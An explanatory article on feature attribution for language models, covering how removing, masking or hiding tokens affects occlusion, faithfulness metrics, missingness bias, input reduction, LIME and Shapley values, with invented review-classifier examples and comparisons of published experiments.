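# Explaining neural sequence models whose inputs are discrete tokens

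## Why is it hard to say how much one token mattered?

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The scores form a heat map over an image, and usually appear as coloured words in a text. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library of the same name, gives the example of an emotion classifier that labels the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" as joy. The colouring puts most of the credit on "thrilled". Developers use such scores to debug a model, look for bias, or check that a decision rests on the right evidence.

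Most of the methods behind the colours either change the input and measure how the output changes, or compute a derivative, the rate at which the output would change if the input changed by a tiny amount. Many of these methods suit images best, and Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, still describe the most advanced techniques as typically made for image classification. An image is still an image after one pixel is darkened slightly, but a word like "not" can't be changed by a tiny amount, and there is no obvious way to leave it blank either.

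### From text to vectors

A language model works with tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, define a token as a word or a part of one. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, while other languages tend to break into smaller pieces: the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens, with three tokens each for "Trägheit" and "Energieinhalt". (This is already a small problem for attribution, since it is not obvious what a score for a third of "Trägheit" would mean. The library of Poché and colleagues reports scores per word by default, partly for this reason.)

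Every model has a fixed vocabulary in which each token has a number. An earlier draft of the same textbook's chapter *Transformers* turns "thanks for all the" into 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The numbers are labels, so token 4001 need not be closer in meaning to token 4000 than token 9 is. The chapter then writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's number and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix, a table with one row per token, picks out the token's embedding, which is the vector the model computes with. In the simplest scheme, the model adds a second vector for the position, so that "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have different representations.

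The table can be large. *Chapter 3 · Embeddings*, a teaching page on mlx.void.app, gives roughly 248,320 rows of 1,024 numbers each for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Training tends to place related tokens near each other. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the example of "cat", which is more related to "dog" than to "democracy". The table has no rows for the points between "cat" and "dog", so the model never receives those vectors from text, even though they can look like shades of meaning.

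A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, uses attention to let each position collect information from other positions, each of which gets a weight. The attention mask is a list of zeros and ones that marks which positions the transformer may read. Hugging Face's *Glossary*, part of the documentation of a widely used model library, presents the mask as a tool for running several texts at once. Padding tokens fill up the shorter texts, and zeros keep the padding out of the computation. The software sets the raw attention score of a masked position to minus infinity, and softmax, the function that turns raw scores into weights adding up to one, then gives that position a weight of exactly zero. The mask can also hide a real word, and *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021)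 tests this as one of several ways to remove a token.

### What a score compares

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, give the general form of an attribution. A text x consists of features x₁ to xₙ, the model returns f(x), and the method assigns each xᵢ a relevance score R(xᵢ) for its contribution to f(x). That leaves "contribution" open. A common reading is a comparison with a text that lacks the token, and Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, write it as

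relevance of xᵢ = f(x) − f(x without xᵢ)

where f is the probability of the class in question. They add at once that the second term has no exact definition, because x without xᵢ is an incomplete input. Somebody has to decide what the model gets instead. The word could vanish and the rest close up. A mask token, a special vocabulary entry such as [MASK], could hold its place. Another word could go in. The rule that settles this is the removal operator, and a score of this kind is always a score under some removal operator.

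Take an invented classifier that reads film reviews and returns the probability that a review is positive:

| Review | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.90 |
| "bad" | 0.10 |
| "not" | 0.40 |
| (empty text) | 0.50 |

Occlusion, or leave-one-out, scores each token by the change in output when that token alone disappears. Delete "not" and the probability falls by 0.80. Delete "bad" and it falls by 0.50. So "bad" gets a large positive score for its part in a positive verdict, even though "bad" on its own pulls the probability 0.40 below that of the empty text. Both figures are correct. The word has different effects in different company, and one number per word can't hold that. (Pixels interact too, so this much would trouble anyone explaining an image classifier.)

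The 0.40 for "not" poses a different problem. Hardly anyone submits the one-word review "not", so training gave the classifier little or no evidence about it. Suppose a second classifier differed from this one only in giving "not" a probability of 0.60. The two would agree on every review that people actually write, but the score of "bad" in "not bad" would drop from 0.50 to 0.30.

### Isolated points in a mostly empty space

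Almost all possible input vectors correspond to no token. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) formally describes the embedding as a map from a vocabulary of M tokens onto exactly M points. These points are sparse. If we group all vectors of 1,024 numbers by which numbers are positive and which are negative, we get 2¹⁰²⁴ groups, or about 10³⁰⁸. The tokens of Qwen3.5-0.8B can fall into at most 248,320 of them.

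The set of texts a model can take as input is finite too. According to *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-2 had 50,257 possible tokens and room for 1,024 at a time, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ full-length inputs. Between any two of those inputs, there are vectors that correspond to no text.

Images differ from token sequences in degree. Pixel values also come in steps, usually 256 per colour, so *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (2026), which treats both kinds of input, calls the values in an image patch only approximately continuous. But raising the brightness by one step leaves the picture looking the same to any viewer, while even the smallest change to a token replaces it with a different token.

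Harbecke and Alt draw the embedding space as a landscape, where the height at each point is the likelihood of the text there as a piece of language. "It's a masterpiece.", "It's a classic.", "It's a disaster." and "It's a failure." are separate spikes. "It's a." and "It's a <UNK>.", where <UNK> is the vocabulary entry for an unknown word, are also points, but unlikely ones. Everywhere else the height is zero, because no tokens correspond to those vectors. Occlusion moves from a tall spike to one of the unlikely points. A gradient, which collects the derivatives with respect to all the numbers in the embeddings, describes an infinitesimal step off the spike, to where no data can lie.

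Low-likelihood inputs can make deletion scores misleading. Harbecke and Alt imagine a sentiment classifier that calls any ungrammatical text negative. It correctly rates "It's a masterpiece." as positive. Deleting a word often breaks the grammar, which changes the prediction to negative, so word after word appears decisive. In a negative review, deleting a word changes nothing, so no word appears to matter. The scores would then reflect the classifier's response to broken grammar and contain no information about sentiment.

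That classifier is hypothetical, and how closely real ones resemble it is an empirical question. Harbecke and Alt nevertheless conclude that researchers should study language models only at points that correspond to possible texts, and should give up gradients as a basis for explanations. Giving up gradients seems to go further than the picture requires. The gradient at "It's a masterpiece." is a true property of the model at a real text, but it may not predict the effect of swapping "masterpiece" for "failure", which is a jump to another point with no text in between.

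Berman and colleagues object more narrowly that tokens are categories, so a small change to one has no meaning, and that a small change to an embedding reveals more about the vector's components than about the token. Their own method still multiplies embeddings by factors between 0 and 1. They argue that a shortened vector for "apple" keeps its direction and does not turn into the vector for "orange". So even people who accept the problem disagree about which changes to embeddings make sense.

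### Three senses of a valid input

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "invalid", which covers at least three different complaints.

An input is *representable* if every position holds a token from the vocabulary. "It's a [MASK]." is representable for a model with [MASK] in its vocabulary. A sentence is not representable if its last word is replaced by a vector halfway between the embeddings of "good" and "bad".

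An input is *in-distribution* if it is of the kind the model met in training, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Hase and colleagues have an example that is representable and fails this test. Take BERT, an early transformer whose vocabulary includes [MASK], and train it to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction by masking, one compares the output for the word with the output for [MASK] alone. No entry in the dictionary is [MASK], so the model cannot have learned that second output from the data. It will depend largely on the random starting weights and the settings of the training run. (BERT did meet [MASK] in its earlier, general training, where it marks a word to guess. Hase and colleagues count the data of the final training stage, which seems right for a classifier, but it does mean that "in-distribution" is incomplete until someone names the training.)

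An input is *plausible* if it could occur in the domain, as a grammatical sentence could in a film review. An input can pass the previous test and still fail this one. Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on ordinary texts together with copies that kept only between 5 and 50 percent of their tokens. A review full of gaps is therefore similar to those classifiers' training data, even though nobody would write such a review.

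The three senses can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. For example, a fluent review in Finnish is plausible, but it is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on English. It can also be hard to check whether an input is out-of-distribution. A researcher could search the training data of the small classifiers in the early experiments, but Llama 3.1 405B, as Jurafsky and Martin note, was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. That much text presumably contains many broken sentences, so it is hard to say whether "It's a." is out-of-distribution for such a model.

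Researchers also disagree about why out-of-distribution inputs are bad. The usual argument goes back to *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which holds that when performance drops after a removal, nobody can tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input caused it. Hase and colleagues find this too weak. They reply that nothing is ambiguous for one particular trained model, because someone replaced the tokens and the output changed. Their own objection is based on what people expect of an explanation. Readers take the scores to show what the model learned from its data, so if the scores depend on a random seed, readers come away believing something false. This objection fits the "not bad" classifier well. The classifier does output 0.40 for "not", but anyone who sees the resulting score for "bad" will take it to be about reviews.

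### The families of methods

Removal methods, the simplest of which is occlusion, take tokens out and record the change in output. Surrogate methods such as LIME run the model on many altered copies of the text and fit a simpler model to the outputs. The simpler model's coefficients are the explanation. Replacement methods, such as Harbecke and Alt's OLM, replace tokens with words that are likely in that position according to a language model. Gradient methods take the derivative of the output with respect to each token's embedding. Path methods, the best known of which is integrated gradients, add up gradients along a path from a baseline to the real text. The baseline is a reference input meant to carry no information.

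All of this is still relevant. The library of Poché and colleagues offers ten attribution methods, four that perturb the input and six that use gradients, and its demonstrations use models as large as Llama 3.1 8B. All ten methods date from 2014 to 2021, and none of them fills the gaps left by removed tokens with likely words.

### Faithfulness and its measures

Different methods and removal operators often give conflicting explanations of the same output, so we need a way to choose between them. The usual criterion is faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people (this is different from the plausibility of an input). An explanation can easily have one without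 the other. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off with a convincing but unfaithful explanation than with no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that asking people to rate explanations doesn't test faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is out of reach, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information by design, so they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

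So the common tests leave people out and go back to the model. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, gave two measures their usual form. Let r be the set of tokens that an explanation picks out, and let p be the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text x. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

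High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model loses confidence when the chosen tokens are removed. Sufficiency should be low, which means the chosen tokens alone are almost enough to support the prediction. If comprehensiveness is negative, the model became more confident without the tokens that were supposed to explain its prediction. Some later work, including *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), reverses sufficiency so that higher is better, so it is easy to misread scores from different papers. For methods that give every token a graded score, DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens in turn and average the results.

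In the "not bad" review, an explanation that picks "not" has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. One that picks "bad" gets 0.50 and 0.80, so "not" scores better on both measures. An explanation that picks both words has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, half that of "not" alone. Tests that erase tokens assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, which is false for "not" and "bad" here. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and are careful not to endorse it.

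Both formulas also use a text with tokens removed. Whoever computes them has to choose a removal operator again, and may give the model the same odd inputs that made the explanation doubtful. The deletion curve, which *RISE* (2018) introduced for images, has the same problem. It removes the inputs one by one, starting with the highest score, and tracks the probability of the class. A small area under the curve counts as good. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, removes the top-scoring inputs throughout the dataset, trains the model afresh on what is left, and measures the loss of accuracy. Retraining gets the model used to the gaps, but it means testing a different model from the one whose output needed explaining.

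## What happens when a token is deleted, masked or hidden?

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, brought occlusion to text under the name of erasure. They erased parts of what a network computes with, from single numbers in an embedding to whole words, and measured how much worse the network then did at its task. Let S(x) be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is close to 0 when the model is confident and right, and it grows as that probability falls. The importance of a word is the relative change

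importance of xᵢ = (S(x without xᵢ) − S(x)) / S(x)

averaged over the texts that contain the word. (In print the subtraction runs the other way round, but then no score could exceed 1, and Li and colleagues report 104 for "masterpiece".)

Most later work uses the plain drop in probability from the previous section. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) measures it for the label the model predicted, whether or not that label is correct. For the invented review "not bad", the plain drop is 0.80 for "not" and 0.50 for "bad". If "positive" is the correct label, the 2016 formula gives 20.9 and 7.7. Both methods rank "not" first, but its score is 2.7 times that of "bad" under the 2016 formula and 1.6 times under the plain drop. Dividing by S(x) also inflates every score when the model was nearly certain to begin with, which probably explains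 the 104.

Occlusion scores also depend on the choice of label. Li and colleagues were looking for errors, so they used the correct label and paid attention to negative scores. In the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", their model did better without "skip", which scored −0.83. With the predicted label, occlusion finds the words that support the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

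Neither formula specifies the removal operator. To erase one number of an embedding, Li and colleagues set it to zero. Feng and colleagues leave out the whole word. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) also credits the 2016 paper for its version of erasure, and it replaces the token with zeros. Two people can therefore both report "erasure scores" even though they gave their models quite different inputs.

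### Six ways to take a word away

Suppose we want to remove "not" from "not bad".

| Operator | What the model gets in place of "not" | Length and positions | Can "bad" still read that position? | Representable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | nothing | one token shorter, "bad" moves up | the position is gone | yes |
| [MASK] | the marker for a hidden word | unchanged | yes | if the vocabulary has [MASK] |
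| [UNK] | the marker for an unknown word | unchanged | yes | if the vocabulary has [UNK] |
| [PAD] | the filler for short texts | unchanged | yes, unless the attention mask hides it | if the vocabulary has [PAD] |
| Zero embedding | a vector of zeros | unchanged | yes | normally not |
| Attention mask set to 0 | "not" itself, unread | unchanged | no | yes, but with a hole |

People who work on images tend to regard text as the easy case. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, write that "we can easily remove words from sentences", unlike objects from pictures. Deleting a word is certainly easy to do. But its neighbours close up, every later token moves forward by one position, and the result is often broken, like "It's a." from the previous section. Here the result is worse than broken in a way, because "bad" is a perfectly plausible review that means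 the opposite. Deletion was supposed to take information away from the classifier, and it has supplied new information instead. (With tokens smaller than words there is a further nuisance: deleting one of the three pieces of "Trägheit" leaves a misspelling.)

Unlike deletion, replacing a token with [MASK] keeps the later tokens in their positions. "Bad" stays in second place, and the marker in front of it shows that something was there. [UNK] keeps the positions too, but it stood for out-of-vocabulary words in training, so the model can treat it as evidence of a rare word. Many newer tokenizers also split rare words into smaller pieces and hardly ever produce [UNK]. With [PAD], the problem is that the attention mask normally hides padding during training. A model that reads [PAD] in the middle of a sentence is therefore reading a vector it hasn't learned to use, even though the token appeared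 in its training batches.

Of the six choices, only a zero embedding usually matches no token in the vocabulary, though it looks the most neutral. It also doesn't empty the position, because BERT still adds a position vector to the zeros and the other tokens can attend to the result.

Setting a token's attention mask to 0 comes closest to real absence. The weights of the other tokens grow so that they still sum to 1. If a position's attention weights on three tokens were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and we hide the first token, the other two weights become 0.6 and 0.4 in the first layer. In later layers, everything shifts a little. The tokens keep their positions, so "bad" is still in second place even though the first word is hidden. Ordinary padding puts zeros only at the ends of a text, so a zero in the middle is a new pattern for most models.

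None of the operators that keep the length gives a plausible input. Deletion sometimes does, as when "a very good film" loses its "very".

In practice, a software default often determines which token replaces the removed one. Inseq, a library for explaining text generators, uses the unknown-word token. If the vocabulary has none, it uses the padding token, and if that is missing too, the end-of-text token. Captum, another widely used library, uses token number 0 by default because, according to its documentation page *Utilities*, 0 is commonly the unknown-word token. But token 0 is padding in BERT's vocabulary and the exclamation mark in GPT-2's. With GPT-2, a user who keeps the default and removes "not" from "not bad" is therefore comparing "not bad" with "! bad". Li and colleagues found that their better sentiment models gave the exclamation mark weight as an intensifier, so it isn't a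 neutral replacement in a review.

Inseq also reports occlusion scores as absolute values, so a word that works against the prediction looks the same as one that supports it. The score for "skip" in the film review would lose its minus sign.

### The running example with a mask

Let the invented classifier return 0.20 for "[MASK] bad" and 0.60 for "not [MASK]". The full review still gets 0.90, and the scores come out differently:

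| Token | Score by deletion | Score by [MASK] |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 |
| "bad" | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |

The invented values make some sense. "Not" followed by a hidden word might well be "not bad" or "not boring", while "not" on its own is hardly a review. Neither column is clearly wrong, because the deletion column compares the original review with a shorter one, while the mask column compares it with one in which a word is hidden.

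The second classifier in the previous section also gave "bad" a score of 0.30, in that case under deletion. The score alone is not enough to tell whether the model or the operator is responsible.

### Which operator costs the least accuracy?

Hase and colleagues ran the most direct comparison in 2021. They trained two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, on each of two datasets from ten random seeds. SST-2 contains film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. SNLI contains pairs of sentences to label by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and measured accuracy under five operators: deletion, the mask token, the zero embedding, the attention mask, and an average over likely replacement words from a language model. All five removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy should come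 from the operator.

Attention masking and the mask token performed best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best operator by up to 1.61 points for BERT and up to 5.48 points for RoBERTa. The largest margins on SST-2 fell between these figures. Deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than attention masking for RoBERTa on SST-2. The zero embedding was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2, and averaging over likely words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator.

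Hase and colleagues read accuracy as a stand-in for how familiar the altered text is to the model. This works only if the operator adds nothing of its own. Take "It's a masterpiece." and remove the last word. A language model may well propose "disaster". The classifier then reads "It's a disaster.", a thoroughly familiar kind of sentence, and correctly calls it negative. The experiment counts this as an error because the original review was positive. At 80 percent removal the language model is writing most of the text itself. So the last place of the likely-word method is weak evidence that its inputs are unfamiliar, and may only show that the filled-in words carried evidence for other labels. (Whether such replacements give better explanations is a separate matter, for a later section.)

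High accuracy can also mislead, because a model can be accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Feng and colleagues shortened questions to one or two meaningless words without changing the model's answers, so its accuracy was the same as on the full questions. They searched for such cases, whereas Hase and colleagues removed tokens at random, so Feng and colleagues' result shows only that high accuracy and unfamiliar inputs can occur together.

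The rest of the ranking is more convincing. Neither the zero embedding nor the mask token adds a word, so the gap of 10.45 points between them looks like a difference in familiarity. Deletion is a mixed case because it sometimes produces a fluent text with a different meaning, as with "bad". Occlusion removes one token at a time, which is a much milder change than removing half of them, so the comparison applies more directly to tests such as sufficiency, which remove most of a text.

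Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured familiarity without going through accuracy, and on a more recent kind of model. They used Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google, and asked how improbable the altered text was according to the model itself. An input counted as out-of-distribution if it was more improbable than 99 percent of 200 original SST-2 sentences. They removed between 10 and 50 percent of the tokens, choosing those that an attribution method had ranked highest. With the instruction-tuned version of Gemma and three different attribution methods, the shares of out-of-distribution inputs were:

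| Operator | Share out-of-distribution |
|---|---|
| Deletion | 20 to 81% |
| Attention mask set to 0 | 63 to 81% |
| Mask token | 93 to 99% |
| Unknown-word token | 97 to 100% |

The mask token, one of the two best operators for BERT and RoBERTa, is close to the worst for Gemma. Part of the reason must be that Gemma learned to predict the next token and was not trained to fill masked gaps. The measure may also contribute. An unfamiliar marker is itself an improbable token and makes the whole text less probable, whereas a deleted word leaves no token to count.

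For a copy of Gemma fine-tuned to classify reviews, no operator went above 2.3 percent. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to damaged text, but they also cite evidence that it erodes the general knowledge of language a model needs to notice such damage. The near-zero figures may mean that the detector stopped working, so they are not a strong reason to trust occlusion on fine-tuned models.

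### Does the model still understand its mask?

Masking a token preserves the input's length and positions. Whether it also keeps the input valid, as people who recommend masking often claim, depends on how the model was trained. BERT and its relatives learned the mask token in pretraining, where it replaced about 15 percent of the tokens. They are then fine-tuned, normally on texts without masks, and may lose what they learned about the token.

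Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, tested whether models handle mask tokens properly by masking every token of every text, leaving only the length as information. A model that does should score at least as well as always guessing the most common class. RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning scored worse. A lack of information doesn't explain a score below that baseline, so the masks themselves must have pushed the models towards wrong answers.

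A fully masked text is an extreme case, and Madsen and colleagues also ran a statistical test at lower levels. The test compares a model's internal vectors for the masked texts with its vectors for validation texts, and it gives the probability of seeing such a difference if the masked texts were of the usual kind. With ordinary fine-tuning, masked texts often failed. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was an exception, and Madsen and colleagues suspect that its 7,542 training examples were too few to make the model forget the token completely. So the validity of a mask can depend on something as incidental as the size of the fine-tuning set. (Including masked texts in the fine-tuning largely cures this, at the price of having to train the model specially.)

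Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they read from left to right and predict the next token, and most of them were never given a mask token. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists the token as optional and associates it with the training of models like BERT. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had to add one to the vocabularies of GPT-J and Pythia, two decoder-only families, and train the models to use it before they could fill in gaps. If someone types "[MASK]" into a prompt for a model without a mask token, it is split into several ordinary tokens. The model can process them and may even infer what the word is for, but this is not the same operation as the masking that did well in 2021.

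### Missingness bias

Fully masked texts that score below the guessing rate are an instance of what Jain and colleagues named missingness bias, in which removal itself shifts the predictions, beyond the effect of the lost information. They found it in images. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the older convolutional type, spreads its predictions fairly evenly over the thousand classes of its test set. When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of each picture at random, the predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. For example, the classifier labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle. A grid of black squares looks like a crossword, so the classifier was apparently responding to the mask and ignoring the parts of the flatworm that were still visible.

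Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and process each patch as a token, so Jain and colleagues could drop patches from the input. When they did, the skew disappeared. The remaining patches kept their original position codes, so in text this is closer to setting a word's attention mask to 0 than to deleting the word.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, turn the idea into a number that works for any classifier. Let pₖ be the share of ordinary inputs that the model assigns to class k, and let qₖ be the share after random removal. Then

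missingness bias = Σₖ qₖ · log(qₖ / pₖ)

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is 0 if the class frequencies stay the same. If a sentiment classifier calls half of all reviews negative, and 80 percent of them once words are missing, the bias is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms.

The measure is easy to compute and needs no correct labels, but it doesn't quite match the definition. Suppose 60 percent of the reviews in a dataset are positive and every word is hidden. A sensible classifier would then predict "positive" every time, because it has no other information to use. Madsen and colleagues treat this as the minimum a model should achieve, yet the formula gives it a score of log(1/0.6), about 0.51, which is higher than the score of the biased classifier above. The measure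 can also fail to detect bad behaviour. If the two classes were equally common, a classifier that swapped every positive and negative prediction would score 0. The measure is probably most trustworthy when only a small share of the input is missing, because a sensible model then has little need to guess.

For language, Sridhar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions, replacing up to 90 percent of the words with the invented string "UNKWORDS". This is another operator, and a tokenizer presumably splits the string into several pieces, so the input may contain more tokens as more words are replaced. They mainly studied MCal, a correction that adjusts the outputs afterwards. They also warn that built-in support for missing features can make the bias worse. Their examples come from XGBoost, a method for tabular data, but the warning is still a reason not to assume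 that the good result for vision transformers carries over to text. Another reason is that 63 to 81 percent of attention-masked inputs appeared out-of-distribution for Gemma.

### Words that cover for each other

Even with a perfect removal operator, single-token occlusion can miss the importance of words that make each other redundant. Suppose a classifier gives another invented review, "a brilliant, wonderful film", a 0.98 probability of being positive. Removing either "brilliant" or "wonderful" alone lowers the probability only to 0.97, because the other word is enough, so each word scores 0.01. Removing both lowers it to 0.55. A reader of the heat map would wrongly conclude that neither adjective mattered.

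"Not bad" has the reverse problem. Its two deletion scores add up to 1.30, but removing both words changes the probability by only 0.40. Each occlusion score measures the effect of removing a single token, so the scores need not add up to the effect of the whole text.

The obvious remedy is to remove tokens in groups, but the number of model runs grows quickly. For a text of 20 tokens, removing each token in turn takes 20 runs besides the original one. Removing every pair takes another 190, and testing every possible subset would take over a million.

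How much the blind spot matters depends on the data. Madsen and colleagues compared leave-one-out with a beam search for the masking order that does the most damage, which accounts for words that become important only after others are masked. They used RoBERTa models trained to cope with masks, and scored each method by how much faster accuracy fell than under random masking. On SST-2 the search scored 56.4 and leave-one-out 51.6. On a synthetic question-answering task the scores were 41.1 and 40.2. These differences are small, but the procedure recalculates the leave-one-out scores after each round of masking, so it can detect the second adjective's importance once the first is masked. An ordinary heat map is computed in a single round and would miss it.

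### Confidence in nonsense

Feng and colleagues reversed the usual occlusion test by removing the unimportant words. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the word with the lowest importance score, recalculates the scores, and stops just before the model's prediction would change. If the scores reflect how much each word matters to the prediction, the remaining words should be the ones that justify it.

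The words left after input reduction usually made little sense to people. For example, a model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", a question from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. A wider search for short remnants left an average of 2.3 words on SQuAD, 1.5 on SNLI and 2.3 on a set of questions about pictures.

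Feng and colleagues tested whether the reduced texts were meaningless by showing them to paid participants. Human scores fell from 80.6 on full questions to 31.7 on reduced ones for SQuAD, and from 76.1 to 40.6 percent for questions about pictures. When asked to choose between a reduced text and one of the same length with words removed at random, people split nearly evenly on most of the tasks. Scores fell much less for some SNLI labels, so some of the reduced texts still carried meaning.

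ResNet-50 changed its answer on the flatworm image when unimportant regions were removed, which makes those regions look important. The models of Feng and colleagues had the opposite problem. They kept their answer even after losing the words it depended on, which makes important words look unimportant. In another SQuAD example, the question was where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised for the Super Bowl. The passage named a practice ground for each of the two teams, so the question can't be answered without "Broncos". That word was the first to be removed, yet the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9, so occlusion would give it a score close to zero.

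Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than to occlusion, which they think correctly shows that the model neglects a word it should need. That seems right for the first step, when only one word has been removed, but it is less clear after five or six removals. Training did not teach these models to be uncertain about a question like "did", so their confidence in such cases may reveal little about how they process whole questions. The importance of the remaining words can also change sharply from one removal to the next. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single supposedly unimportant word was removed.

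These experiments used models from before transformers became standard, and input reduction searches for bad cases, so the results don't show how often current models behave this way. But they do show that a low occlusion score can mean either that the model didn't need the word or that its confidence didn't drop when a word it needed was removed.

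## What do LIME and SHAP measure on a text?

In "a brilliant, wonderful film", each adjective scored only 0.01 because occlusion never removed both at once. LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular attribution methods, remove tokens in many combinations and divide the total effect among them. Suppose only the two adjectives can be removed. Adding "brilliant" raises the probability by 0.42 if "wonderful" is missing and by 0.01 if it is present, so "brilliant" scores the average, 0.215. "Wonderful" gets the same score, and the two add up to 0.43, the full difference between 0.98 with both adjectives and 0.55 with neither. This captures the joint effect that occlusion missed, but the model now has to process texts with many tokens missing instead of one.

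### How LIME builds an explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The surrogate model that it fits is normally linear. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the default software does:

1. Count the distinct words in the text and call the number d. Draw a number s from 1 to d, all equally likely, and pick s of the words at random. Write down a vector z with a 1 for each word to keep and a 0 for each word to remove.
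2. Build the text that belongs to z by deleting every copy of the removed words.
3. Run the model on this text and record its output f(z), usually the probability of one class.
4. Give the text a weight π = exp(−D² / 2ν²), where D = 1 − √(1 − s/d) is the cosine distance between z and a vector of ones. The kernel width ν is 0.25 by default.
5. After 5,000 such texts, find the linear function g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π (f(z) − g(z))². (The software adds a penalty on large coefficients, which hardly matters with this many texts.)

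The coefficient βⱼ is the score of word j.

Most of the changes LIME makes to a text are large, although the "local" in its name suggests small ones. When a text has 20 distinct words, the average copy loses 10.5 of them. Only one copy in twenty loses a single word, as in occlusion, and another one in twenty loses every word. The weights correct this only partly. A copy with half its words left has a weight of 0.50, compared with 1 for the full text, and the weighted average loss is still about 30 percent of the words.

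These copies don't look much like language. *Black box text classifiers*, a tutorial for ELI5, another library that follows the LIME algorithm, shows one that begins "As my kidney , isn' any can", where "isn'" is what remains of "isn't". The version of LIME in Poché and colleagues' library, Interpreto, has a default perturbation probability of 0.5. If each of 20 words is removed with that probability, only about 2 in 100,000 copies lose exactly one word. The library draws 100 copies by default.

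Deleting words at random makes more sense for the models that LIME first explained. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. The classifier used only the set of words in each post, not their order, so deleting words just gave it a smaller set. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. This success doesn't depend on whether the altered posts were grammatical.

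LIME's documentation describes a second mode for models that read word order, such as transformers. In this mode, each occurrence of a word gets its own score, and the software replaces a removed word with the string "UNKWORDZ". Other variants fill the gaps with words that BERT proposes, or adapt the sampling to long prompts.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The other method starts from a problem in game theory, which is how to divide a team's winnings fairly when members contribute different amounts in different company. The Shapley value, from 1953, adds the members one at a time in a random order, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over all orders. For a text, the members are the tokens and the winnings are the model's output. If F is the set of all n tokens and f(S) the output when only the tokens in S are present, the score of token i is

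φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of tokens in S.

The factor in front gives every size of S the same total weight. In a text of 20 tokens, the occlusion score therefore has a weight of one twentieth in the Shapley value, as does the effect of adding the token when all the others are missing. On average, half of the other tokens are missing.

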